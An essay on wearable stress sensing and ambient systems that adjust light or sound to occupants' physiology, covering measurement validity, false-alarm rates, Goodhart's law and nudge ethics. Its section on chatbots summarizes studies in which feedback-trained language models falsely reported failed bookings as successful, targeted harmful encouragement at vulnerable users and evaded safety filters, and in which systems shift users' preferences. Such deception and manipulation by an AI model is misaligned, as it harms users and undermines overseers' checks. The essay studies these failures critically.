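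Positive emotions are even harder to find in the body. *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions* (Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues, 2022) pooled 180 studies with 6,546 participants, covering 11 emotions, including contentment, joy and gratitude. On average, these emotions produced weak and highly variable increases in autonomic activity, or none. A sensor meant to measure wellbeing therefore has little to detect except the absence of arousal, which a bored or sad person at a desk may also show.

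Defenders of distinct patterns can reply that each person may have a stable pattern that disappears when researchers average across people. One person's fear might show mainly in sweat and another's mainly in breathing. The data were also incomplete. Siegel and colleagues trained a program to recognize emotions from combinations of signals, but most studies had recorded only a few signals, so the team had to estimate more than half of the values. Film clips in a laboratory may also be too mild to produce the full response.

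In a newer approach, software looks for recurring bodily states without using labels for the emotions the experimenters meant to induce. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* describes a study of healthy older adults who watched short clips chosen to elicit five emotions. The states the software found could have appeared at any time, but they clustered in some emotion trials more than in others, which is evidence of real structure in the combined signals. However, everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or another order effect could have produced part of the clustering.

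A classifier that tells emotions apart in a study may not do so as well in an office. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* explains that researchers usually start with categories such as anger and fear, pick clips or stories that evoke the most typical cases of each, and train a classifier on the labelled recordings. The classifier may then succeed because the clips were so different. People's feelings in an office are mixed and untypical, which may make them harder to classify.

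An ambient system may only need to measure how aroused a person is and whether the state is pleasant, without identifying the specific emotion. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* summarizes research that links skin conductance mainly to arousal, and heart rate and facial muscle activity mainly to pleasantness. In daily life, though, heart rate seems a poor guide to pleasantness. Siepe and colleagues point to earlier studies in which wearable stress measures rose with good moods as well as bad ones. Skin conductance is a reasonable sign of arousal in a person who isn't hot or exercising, but it doesn't show whether the state is pleasant, which is more important.

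### A ring that detects sweat with light

Better hardware could at least measure arousal better. In November 2026, news sites reported on a smart ring from the University of Southern California that measures sweat-gland activity without electrodes, which tend to lose contact with the skin. According to *Detecting Human Stress with Light* (Optics & Photonics News, 2026), the ring shines two near-infrared wavelengths into the finger. Water absorbs one of them, so the reading changes as sweat enters the skin, and the other serves as a reference. The same optics measure heart rate and HRV. A small neural network on the ring combines the signals, so raw body data doesn't have to leave the device, which matters for privacy at work.

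*The ultimate mood ring senses your stress before you* (McRae, 2026) reports in its headline that a stress-sensing ring is 92% accurate. Вильтовский's article on the Russian site Lifehacker, *В США создали умное кольцо, которое определяет уровень стресса с помощью света*, gives detailed figures. In short tests with six people, the ring correctly distinguished stress from relaxation 92.3% of the time, compared with 78% for a conventional electrode sensor. After two people had worn the devices for 12 hours, accuracy was 79.6% for the ring and 57.4% for the electrode sensor.

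With six people, one wearer with unusual bodily responses can shift the average by several points. Accuracy also rose to 100% when the researchers added exercise and heat, which should have made the task harder. Results from very small groups often vary this way. The team plans a far better test, a year-long study of 40 people in offices.

Another figure in the coverage, 86%, is how closely the ring's optical signal agreed with that of gel electrodes. The ring is therefore good at measuring sweat-gland activity, which was the engineering problem, but agreement with another sweat sensor can't show that the wearer was stressed.

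Other teams add more sensors. Northwestern University's *Wearable polygraph detects hidden stress* (2026) describes a chest patch that records heart and lung sounds, movement, skin temperature, heat flow and sweat. John Rogers, who led its development, says even three or four measures are not enough to determine stress reliably. If Rogers is right, the pulse sensor in an earphone is unlikely to do so on its own.

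### What could count as the truth?

Researchers can test a stress detector only if they know when a person was stressed. The Garmin studies relied on people's own reports, and a maker of wearables could object that people are poor judges of their own stress. Rogers, quoted in Wearable Technologies' *Wearable Device Detects Hidden Stress*, says the body sometimes shows stress before a person is aware of it. Infants and some elderly patients can't report their feelings.

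The objection has some force. One question about stress can't cover everything the word means, and people may use the scale differently from day to day. But random error in the answers can't explain the student result. Statisticians call the share of variation in a measure that isn't random error its reliability, and they relate the correlation they observe to the true one as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answers × reliability of watch)

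The standardized figure for stress, 0.026, is roughly a correlation. If half the variation in each measure were random error, the true correlation would be 0.026 / 0.5, or about 0.05. A true correlation of 0.3, which is still modest, would shrink to 0.026 only if more than 90% of the variation in each measure were error. The students' answers and the watch's scores seem to measure largely different things.

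Body signals and people's own reports may both still be worth measuring. Siepe and colleagues argue that sensor data could help predict later mental health because it contains information that people's answers lack. Weeks of bodily tension might matter for a person's health even if she feels fine, which would be a reason to show her the data or recommend a check-up. But the tension would not show that she is stressed in the sense she means when she buys a lamp advertised as calming.

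The alternatives to self-report also have problems. Experimenters can label every reading taken during a stressful task as stress, but some people enjoy tasks such as mental arithmetic. Companies can compare their device with others, but two devices can agree and both be wrong, for example if both register the effects of coffee as stress. Oura's *Inside the Ring: Daytime Stress* states that the company checked its stress algorithm against "other well-established solutions" as well as user surveys. UC Irvine (2026) describes a wristband that tracks molecular markers of stress alongside physiological ones and calls the result objective. Molecular markers may measure the body's stress response more reliably, but researchers would still need to test how that response relates to the feelings people report.

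Fried calls wearable data a crucial source, but says in Leiden University's account that "there's no such thing as objective data" because all data comes with measurement error and gaps.

The right test depends on what the operator promises. A promise that people will feel less stressed must be tested against their own reports, collected often and with more than one question. A promise of better concentration should be tested against the quality of their work, and a promise of better health against medical evidence gathered over years. Wellbeing in the broad sense of how well someone's life is going can't be checked against a measurement taken at a single moment, and whether being calm is good for a person is a separate question.

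### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose engineers solve these problems well enough to build a good detector, and it monitors a person who is stressed 10% of the time. It has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 80% of the moments when she is stressed, and 80% specificity, so it stays silent at 80% of the moments when she isn't.

Out of 1,000 moments, she is stressed at 100, and the detector flags 80 of those. At the other 900 it gives a false alarm 20% of the time, which makes 180. The share of alarms that are right is

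80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

More than two in three alarms are false, although the detector is right 80% of the time overall. She has nine times as many calm moments as stressed ones, so even a low error rate in the calm ones produces many false alarms. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a broken detector that never gave an alarm would be right 90% of the time.

In a laboratory session split evenly between stress and rest, 80% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Accuracy figures from such sessions are therefore a poor guide to how often a sensor would be right on an ordinary day. Specificity would have to reach 91% for half of the alarms in her case to be correct, and 98% for four in five to be correct.

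If the room checked her every five minutes over an eight-hour day and acted on every alarm, it would act about 25 times, and about 17 of those times she would not have been stressed. It would also miss about two of her ten or so stressed intervals.

Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several readings in a row, as both Karlsruhe prototypes do. If each reading went wrong independently, requiring three in a row would cut the 180 false alarms to about 7. About 88% of alarms would then be right, though the detector would catch only half of the stressed moments. But real errors are not independent. Coffee that raises the pulse at 10:00 will probably still be raising it seconds or even minutes later, so later readings would repeat the mistake. Waiting therefore removes brief disturbances, such as poor skin contact, much better than arousal from causes other than stress.

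Whether 31% is good enough depends on what the room does in response. With 180 false alarms for every 80 correct ones, acting is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct action is more than 2.25 times the harm of a needless one. Slightly dimming the lamp might meet that condition, since it would barely bother a calm person. A voice in someone's ear telling them to relax while they are happily working probably would not. A system that learns from results has a further problem, because most of its examples would come from moments when there was no stress to relieve.

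The simplest remedy is for the software to ask the occupant before dimming the light. She could then reject most of the false alarms, and her answers would give the software information about her feelings that its sensors don't provide. But the questions would interrupt her about 25 times a day at this rate of alarms.

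## What goes wrong when a system optimizes the signal?

A controller that never collects reports of how the occupant feels has only its signal to guide it. Heart rate variability (HRV) is already a weak sign of calm, and it can become a weaker one when software adjusts light and sound to raise it.

Goodhart's law, in its familiar form, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original version, in which a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

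Bose (2026), in *Why Meditation Wearables Fail*, puts the problem in symbols. It arises when

arg max<sub>π</sub> E[R<sub>proxy</sub>] ≠ arg max<sub>π</sub> E[V<sub>target</sub>]

Here π is a policy, R<sub>proxy</sub> is the score the device measures, V<sub>target</sub> is the benefit its makers intend, and E is the average outcome. The policy that earns the highest average score (left side) may not be the policy that does the most good (right side).

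### Three settings for one room

Suppose an office can switch between three settings, and that we know how each affects one worker. The numbers are invented.

| Setting | HRV score, 0 to 100 | Felt focus, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh white light | 42 | 5.0 |
| Soft daylight | 55 | 6.5 |
| Dim amber light and slow music | 70 | 3.0 |

The amber light makes her drowsy. Her HRV is high because her body is at rest, and she can barely follow what she is reading. Designers who tested only the first two settings would conclude that HRV is a good proxy for focus, because 13 more points of HRV came with 1.5 more points of focus. If they extended that line to the amber setting, they would predict a focus score of about 8.2.

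A controller that maximizes HRV will settle on amber. The sensor is accurate and the learning rule works as intended, so more data would only make the controller settle on amber sooner.

### How a useful signal stops being useful

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways that optimizing a signal can go wrong. The mildest is selecting on noise. In their model, the measured score is the true value plus random error, so the setting with the best score probably got there partly by luck and partly through a real effect.

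Suppose a controller tries 20 light settings on a worker and picks the one that seems to lower her pulse the most. The settings' true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 beat per minute, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 2. On average, the chosen setting will seem to lower her pulse by about 4.2 beats per minute. But true differences between settings account for only a fifth of the variance in the measurements, since 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2, so the true reduction will average about 0.8. This is better than picking a setting at random, which would have no effect on average, but the controller overestimates the reduction fivefold.

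*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests this form seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule tells a designer how far to discount a high score. The discount corrects the estimate, but if every setting has the same amount of error, the ranking stays the same. The controller then picks the same light as before, and would need more measurements to choose better.

Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that if extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are common enough, strongly optimizing the measure can be useless for the goal or even harm it. HRV is prone to such errors because a single missed heartbeat can inflate the reading many times over. Without a good error filter, a controller could end up selecting lighting that makes the wearer fidget and disturb the sensor.

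The amber setting illustrates another form of the problem, in which optimization pushes the system beyond the range where a correlation held. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes it as harder to anticipate than noise because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. Tests in white light and daylight would have missed the drowsiness, however many were run.

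A third form can occur within the familiar range, when a system acts on a signal that does not cause the goal. Calm people often have high HRV, but so do people who breathe slowly for any reason. If a pulsing lamp leads a worker to take six breaths a minute, her HRV will rise whether or not she feels calmer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel in language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but a program that rewards length will get longer answers that are no more informative.

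### Bose on meditation wearables

Bose applies the law to devices sold as meditation aids. The Muse headband plays soothing audio when the wearer's EEG looks calm. HeartMath's sensors score "coherence", which is high when heart rate rises and falls in a smooth, regular wave. Bose expects such devices to fail in three ways.

The first problem is proxy mismatch, where the signal can occur in states other than the intended one. For example, people who are drowsy or feel detached from their surroundings can also have a calm EEG.

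The second problem is that wearers can take shortcuts. Jaw tension or a particular head position can change an EEG reading, and slow breathing can earn a high score for someone who is thinking about a shopping list. Bose is most concerned that a wearer may learn to suppress her feelings instead of settling them. The device would reward the quieter signals either way.

The third is failure to transfer, where the wearer is calm with the device on and unchanged with it off.

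The paper presents an argument but no new data, and its evidence does not establish its claim that every current device shares this flaw. Bose accepts that a device works if the easiest way to get a high score is to use the real skill. The argument therefore depends on how often people find an easier way, which Bose does not say. The evidence on suppression comes from research on intensive meditation, not from people using wearables.

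The suppression argument also fits some signals better than others. Bose writes that suppression lowers the low-frequency part of HRV. Coherence devices reward the waves produced by breathing six times a minute, which fall within that part at 0.1 cycles per second. Someone suppressing her feelings would therefore probably score worse on a coherence device, though she might still score well on one that rewards dry skin or a quiet EEG.

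### What the trials found

If Bose is right, training should change the signal more reliably than it changes how people feel. *Efficacy and Methodology of Remote Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Interventions* (Vann-Adibe, Tsui and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies in which people practised biofeedback at home, on average for 22 minutes a day over seven weeks. Compared with control groups, heart rate variability rose by 0.44 standard deviations and depression fell by 0.41. The effects on stress and anxiety were not statistically significant.

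The stress result supports Bose, since many of these devices promise to reduce stress. The depression result counts against the idea that training improves only the signal, although it lost significance in four of ten reanalyses that each left out one study. It also doesn't show that higher HRV caused the improvement. The control groups were on a waiting list, received usual care or had no treatment, so nobody practised with a sham device. Daily quiet time, contact with researchers and the expectation of feeling better could all have helped.

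In *Physiological adaptation during heart rate variability biofeedback in young adults*, Panayotova and Velikova (2026) followed 47 medical students for about three months. Stress, anxiety and depression fell sharply in the trained group, but the researchers had deliberately put the more distressed students there, and the gap between the groups narrowed over time. Some of these students would probably have improved without training. The trained group's gains in RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, levelled off after about 14 sessions.

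Some evidence suggests that effects last outside the session. *The Influence of Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback on Cardiac Regulation* reports resting HRV before and after a course of training. In the trained group, SDNN rose from 54 to 63 ms. Breathing rate did not change significantly, so slower breathing during the recording is unlikely to explain the rise. But the control group's SDNN fell from 69 to 63 ms, so both groups finished at the same level. Part of the trained group's gain may have been a return to average from a low start.

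Bose summarizes two reviews of neurofeedback, which trains people to change their own EEG. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Arns and colleagues found that it reduced inattention and hyperactivity in people with ADHD, but they could not show that the EEG changes caused the improvement. In 2024, Treves and colleagues reviewed neurofeedback for mindfulness and found fairly consistent changes in brain signals during sessions, but inconsistent evidence of transfer or better mental health.

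This evidence makes failure to transfer a serious possibility but doesn't show that it is typical. It provides little information about shortcuts. To detect them, researchers would have to find out what people were doing when their scores went up.

### Two optimizers in one loop

People using biofeedback know they are trying to raise a score, but someone in an ambient system may not know that a score exists. Her body and habits still adapt to what the room does, so the loop contains two optimizers, the software and the occupant, and she can game the score without meaning to.

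Suppose a room plays music its occupant enjoys whenever her pulse stays high. People tend to repeat whatever brings them something pleasant, often without noticing, so she might gradually start tensing up during dull tasks. Her habits could also counteract the software. If dim amber light makes her sleepy, she may drink coffee, which raises her pulse. The software would classify the faster pulse as stress and dim the light further, which would make her even sleepier.

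Deliberate gaming is easier to analyse. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models people who pretend to be a different type of person to get better incentives. Pretending means acting against their real preferences, so it is worthwhile only when they gain more from the incentives than they lose by doing so. A regulator can discourage pretending by changing that balance. Deterrence doesn't work on occupants who don't know they are gaming the system, so designers have to change what the system rewards.

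### Making the person easier to satisfy

So far the system has searched for settings that produce a good score from the person as she is, but it could also raise the score by changing her.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this in programs that choose what content to show people. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a program that maximizes engagement over a long period has an incentive to move people towards the easier ones. In the paper's simulation, a program trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences to a single point. One that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The simulated users followed a mathematical model of how preferences change, so the result shows that the incentive exists but not how strongly real people would respond.

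The same thing could happen with a body signal. EarStreAM judges stress against the wearer's own baseline. Suppose a similar product updated that baseline every month, and a worker's resting pulse crept up from 68 to 74 over a hard winter. If the product counted a pulse more than 10% above baseline as stress, her threshold would rise from about 75 to about 81. The product would record fewer stressful moments and report an improvement, although her resting pulse had gone up.

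Carroll, Foote and colleagues give a general account in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In standard reinforcement learning, the reward for an action depends on the situation. In their model, it also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ.

In their main example, a program can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first he hates them, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later one earns +100. If the program adds up his reactions over H steps, the total is

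−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Leaving him alone yields zero reward, so converting him yields more whenever H is greater than 2. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after changing. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than without it, a program that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

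Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and erodes trust later, so a program that plans over a short period will choose it even where one that plans further ahead might not. The paper compares eight definitions of what such a system should maximize. Each either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

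### Evidence from chatbots

Chatbots provide the best experimental evidence of what happens when a system learns from people's reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. In another test, only 2% of users rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to recognize those users from clues about their personality and gave harmful encouragement only to them. A check on average users would have missed the problem. Similarly, a room that an ambient system adjusts to suit most people could be bad for a few.

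*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta trained chat characters to be engaging. They used a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, as a proxy for engagement. For successful versions, it typically scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's in 50% to 65% of comparisons. For version 12 the figure reached 70.7%, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Engagement is itself only a proxy for whether the conversations did people any good.

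*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested that question in randomized trials with 3,534 people. The researchers adjusted a chatbot to act more or less eager for a relationship with the user. In the first conversation, people rated the eager versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. People who talked to the eager versions also became more attached, and four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health. The researchers set the chatbot's behaviour directly rather than training it on feedback, but the result shows how early ratings can mislead. They could similarly mislead a lighting system that learns mainly from its first week.

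Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from learning what people like. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that chatbots' tendency to flatter users arises mostly before they are trained on people's preferences, when they learn from general text and example answers. A system can therefore have undesirable tendencies before it has learned anything from its user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the replies people prefer are only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate.

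Detecting someone's mood may also change what a system tells her. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found that seven chatbots withheld 28% to 46% of their criticisms when the person they were judging was the user. Most withheld even more after learning that the user was sad, lonely or distressed. A phone that holds messages until its owner's pulse settles could similarly keep bad news from her on the days she most needs to act on it.

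### What might help

Bose would stop rewarding calm. The proposed headband detects when attention starts to wander and plays a short neutral tone, with no scores, badges or soothing sounds. This removes the most obvious reason to look for a shortcut. But if the wearer finds the tone annoying, silence becomes the reward, and she could get it by holding her jaw in a position that hides wandering from the sensor. The idea is also hard to apply to a lamp, which is supposed to change the person's state directly rather than prompt her to change it herself.

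Designers can also limit how hard the system optimizes. After version 12, Nie and colleagues decided to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Engagement rose again in later versions, but one failure in eight public releases is little evidence for an exact threshold.

How a limit works matters as much as its level. If the controller in the invented office counted HRV scores above 60 as 60, amber would still score higher than daylight, 60 to 55. To avoid choosing amber, the controller would have to reject settings that push HRV above the worker's usual range while she is awake and working.

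Designers can also limit how much a system changes the person. In the recommender simulation, Carroll and colleagues added a penalty for moving preferences away from where they would have gone without the program. On their measure, this policy scored better than both alternatives while keeping users engaged. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the size and the speed of such shifts, compared with a suitable baseline. For teaching software the baseline might be a human tutor, and for a smart lamp it could be an ordinary lamp with a switch. But somebody has to choose the baseline and measure the shift, and a strict limit would also block changes the person would welcome.

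Removing the device tests for harm that a limit fails to prevent. Bose proposes a ten-week version for meditators:

- Weeks 1 and 2: the headband records but gives no cues.
- Weeks 3 to 8: it gives cues, except in one session a week.
- Weeks 9 and 10: the person meditates without it.

The device succeeds only if people notice their wandering attention sooner in the last two weeks than in the first two. The test needs a control group, because ten weeks of meditation might improve attention anyway. It also uses both EEG and app prompts in earlier weeks but only app prompts at the end, so a change in method could look like a change in skill. Longer follow-up is possible, as in *Effects of heart rate variability biofeedback training in athletes exposed to stress* (Deschodt-Arsac, Lalanne and colleagues, 2018), which measured anxiety and heart signals again 12 weeks after training ended, though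 with only 12 trained students and 6 controls.

Ambient systems need a different standard, because most do not claim to teach a skill. Glasses are useful even though wearing them doesn't improve a person's eyesight after they come off. Suppose a worker's average stress is 4.0 before she gets the lamp and 3.2 while she uses it. If it returns to 4.0 when someone takes the lamp away, the lamp helped while it was there. If it rises to 4.6 and stays there, she has become dependent on the lamp.

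Designers can also use several measures at once. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reward that combines engagement, emotional fit and safety, with a hard limit on total harm. They have not tested it, and such a reward depends heavily on the weights. In the invented office, put focus on a 100-point scale and let w be the weight on HRV:

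daylight = 55w + 65(1 − w) = 65 − 10w

amber = 70w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 40w

Daylight scores higher if w is below 0.7, and amber scores higher if it is above. Adding a second goal can help even with the first. The MIT room, for example, produced more focus when it was also optimized for recovery. But the measures need to fail in different ways. Pulse readings from a ring and an earphone would both miss the drowsiness, but a count of typing errors might reveal it.

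At least one measure should stay out of the reward, because anything the system optimizes can become another target. When Williams and colleagues used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Nie and colleagues got a more useful warning from a second reward model, built from internal test conversations. It scored version 12 higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. In the office, somebody could ask the worker once a week how well she could concentrate, and keep her answers out of the controller's reward. After a few weeks of amber light, those answers would show that the goal needed changing.

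## Is changing a person's surroundings to change their state a nudge or manipulation?

Suppose the worker's weekly answers show that she concentrates well and feels calmer, but she has no idea that her lamp follows her pulse. The system has achieved its real goal as well as a better score. Somebody could still object that her employer has been managing her mood without telling her.

Philosophers have debated objections like these for nearly two decades, mostly in arguments about nudges. A nudge is a change to people's choices or surroundings that steers them without forbidding options or changing incentives much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their book *Nudge* (2008). They argued that people make most decisions quickly, using mental shortcuts, so small details of the setting (the "choice architecture") can have large effects. A cafeteria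 manager who puts fruit at eye level will sell more of it, even though the cake is still available at the same price. *23 Ways to Nudge* (Caraban, Karapanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of organ donation in Europe. Over 90% of people count as donors where they have to opt out, compared with 15% where they have to opt in.

Thaler and Sunstein had choices in mind when they described nudges. A lamp that dims when someone's pulse rises seems to fit their description because it forbids nothing and costs her nothing, but it changes her state rather than a particular choice. That state may then affect many later choices. A worker calmed by the light might agree to stay late, or not object to a bad decision in a meeting.

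Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that inducing emotions can threaten autonomy. People decide partly by checking an action against their values, and emotions help by making those values vivid, so anyone who can induce emotions can interfere with that check. Farina is mainly concerned with future systems that recognize emotions accurately. Wearables do not yet do this in daily life, but a system can change someone's mood without first reading it correctly.

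Calling something a nudge doesn't rule out manipulation. Caraban and colleagues found 23 nudging techniques in 71 articles on interactive technology and sorted them into six groups, one of which they named "deceive". They also use a grid by Hansen and Jespersen that classifies nudges by whether they work on automatic or reflective thinking and whether people can see their purpose and means. An unexplained lamp that follows a person's pulse works on automatic thinking and hides its purpose, which Hansen and Jespersen call manipulation of behaviour.

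### Does every room influence people anyway?

In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) responds to critics by arguing that nudges leave people free to choose, and that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a room has to have some lighting, which will affect the people in it. If influence is unavoidable, it makes no sense to object to influence as such, and the manager may as well pick the arrangement that does the most good.

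This works for an ordinary lamp but not for a closed-loop system that adjusts the brightness in response to the occupant's pulse.

ordinary lamp: B = c

closed-loop lamp: B(t) = f(p(t))

Every room has to have some level of lighting, but that level doesn't have to depend on anyone's physiological state, because the designer can always choose a constant, a timer or a switch. So the argument that some choice is unavoidable can excuse an employer for picking 400 lux over 300, but not for making the lights respond to anyone's heartbeat.

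A defender might answer that once the sensor exists, leaving the lamp alone is also a decision, because the worker then sits under harsh light that the system could have softened. That is a good reason to offer her the system. But it depends on her benefiting when the light responds to her pulse, which no study has yet shown, and the argument from inevitability was supposed to work without such evidence.

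The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, early critics of *Nudge*, partly agree with Sunstein. They accept that if inertia or the order of the options would have swayed someone anyway, a deliberate nudge doesn't make her action any less her own. They worry more about influence that someone adds without having to, and a pulse-driven lamp adds influence of this kind.

### Deliberating, noticing and resisting

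Hausman and Welch separate freedom, which depends on the options a person has, from autonomy, which depends on her control over her own judgement. In *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Collins quotes their example. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has fewer options, but she has weighed them and decided. A person who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message has lost no options, yet the decision is hardly his. Hausman and Welch call this kind of influence "alarmingly intrusive", even when it is for his own good. By this reasoning, a manager who orders a tense worker to take a break may respect her more than one who quietly dims her light, because she can argue with an order.

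Their critics reply that much harmless influence bypasses deliberation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people usually accept what a credible source tells them without thinking it through, and nobody calls that manipulation. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that both sides of the nudge debate have a mistaken view of the mind, and that nudging need not threaten autonomy once they drop it. To develop this, one could argue that quick, automatic thinking also responds to reasons. A default pension plan, for instance, works partly as a recommendation from whoever chose it. That is a fair defence of defaults, but it doesn't carry over well to the lamp, because amber light gives the worker no evidence that she ought to be calm.

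In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) asks whether people could notice the influence. He holds that a watchful person should be able to spot each use as it happens. A general announcement isn't enough, since a company that admitted to using subliminal messages would still be using them. Fruit placed at eye level passes Bovens's test. A lamp that fades over half a minute is harder to judge, because a person might see the light change but can't see her own pulse, so she has no way to connect the two.

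The philosopher Yashar Saghai tries, by adding a condition, to defend the idea that nudges preserve freedom of choice. A nudge must keep every option open, and the person must also be able to resist it with little effort if she doesn't want what it promotes. This requires that she be able to notice the pressure and hold back her response, and that her circumstances not undermine either ability. Saghai lists time pressure, fatigue, anxiety, distraction, perceived authority and stress as circumstances that undermine them.

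A system for relieving stress acts when its sensors indicate that a person is stressed. If the reading is right, a lamp that dims to calm a worker does so when she is least able to notice and resist. A shopper who is nudged towards fruit can still decide not to buy it, but the worker can't decide to stop her heartbeat from slowing. She can only turn the lamp back up or leave the room, which her employer may make easy or difficult.

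Saghai's test also does not apply to people who have no view about the result, because it depends on what would happen if the person did not want it. Saghai accepts this and says that influences which create a preference where none existed are not nudges, though they may still be permissible. This limits the test's use for ambient systems, since most people have no view about how fast they should breathe while listening to music.

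### Nudges that keep adjusting

A cafeteria manager who nudges people toward fruit arranges one display for everybody. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for influence that software personalizes and continually updates using data about each person. Hypernudges differ partly in being more powerful, since a display that adapts to each customer should sell more fruit than one that suits the average customer.

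It also makes the influence harder to examine. Anyone can inspect a fixed display, and customers can compare notes about it. Suppose two colleagues sit side by side, and one's lamp dims when her pulse passes 75 while the other's dims at 82. The next month, both thresholds change. Neither the colleagues nor a journalist or union official visiting for a day could work out the rule by watching.

*Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, a 2025 paper on ambient environments, describes how such systems anticipate their users. A car that unlocks as its owner approaches acts before she does, and systems that use machine learning may also detect something before she does. A person can't easily object in advance to a response to a state she hasn't yet noticed.

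A learning controller can also learn to use changes people don't notice, even if nobody intends it to. A worker might turn the lamp back up whenever it goes amber quickly, but leave it alone when it fades slowly. Software that scores each method by its effect on her pulse will then learn to fade the lamp slowly, because she doesn't undo the changes she fails to notice.

### The case for mindless computing

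Some designers defend influencing people without their awareness as a better way to help them. In 2015 Alexander Adams, Jean Costa and colleagues proposed "mindless computing", arguing that most technology for changing behaviour asks people to log meals, study charts and stay motivated, and often fails because their motivation runs out. Adams and colleagues found that only 11 of 176 systems relied on automatic thinking, according to Caraban and colleagues.

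*Mindless Computing* describes two alternatives to tools that depend on attention and willpower. One is a plate that uses an illusion to change how large a portion looks. The other is a phone app that alters the pitch of a speaker's voice and plays it back through headphones as she talks, which can influence the way she speaks. Neither requires effort. This is a strong advantage, because tools that require effort may do the least for people who are exhausted or overwhelmed.

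The technology Adams and colleagues designed can work without people being aware of it, but it doesn't require them to be unaware. A person who knows how an optical illusion works still sees it. If someone bought the plate for herself, knowing exactly what it does, the objections from Bovens and from Hausman and Welch would lose most of their force. They would apply again if a restaurant used the same plate to sell smaller portions at the old price.

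The label "mindless" has since become loose. *Persuasive technologies for modifying food habits*, a 2026 review, still treats the "mindless approach" as a main strand of research on eating. But its examples include HealthyWage, a commercial service that uses people's fear of losing money, an influence its users could hardly overlook.

Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, takes the opposite side. Akhtar examined 134 interactive systems from the past thirty years and found that the system set the pace in 51 of them. For 56 of the 134, the published paper did not discuss the inner states the system collected. The sample is a personal selection of notable designs, so these figures don't describe the whole field. Akhtar wants technology that helps people pause and interpret their own experience, and values slowness only when people choose it. Reflection is the wrong goal for some devices,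 such as a bedside lamp for someone who can't sleep. But Akhtar's condition about choice still applies to the lamp, since that person can choose it before going to bed.

### Hidden and open manipulation

Bioethicists usually place forms of influence on a scale from rational persuasion to coercion. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* notes that "manipulation" then covers everything in between, even dressing smartly for a job interview, which makes the term too broad to be useful.

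Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more narrowly, as hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This explains why an unannounced lamp seems worse than a manager's order. Klenk asks what exactly has to be hidden. The worker can see the light, but she may not know its purpose, how it affects her body, or that her pulse triggered it. If not knowing how the light works on her body were enough, nearly every lamp would be manipulative, since few people know how light affects them.

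Klenk also argues that manipulation can be open. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing to make the house smell like a home, and buyers may know why. Some subscription services make cancelling so tiresome that customers give up, even though they recognize the trick. Ambient systems could also manipulate people openly. A lamp that turned red above the desk of anyone who tensed up, in view of the whole office, would hide nothing but still pressure people to look calm.

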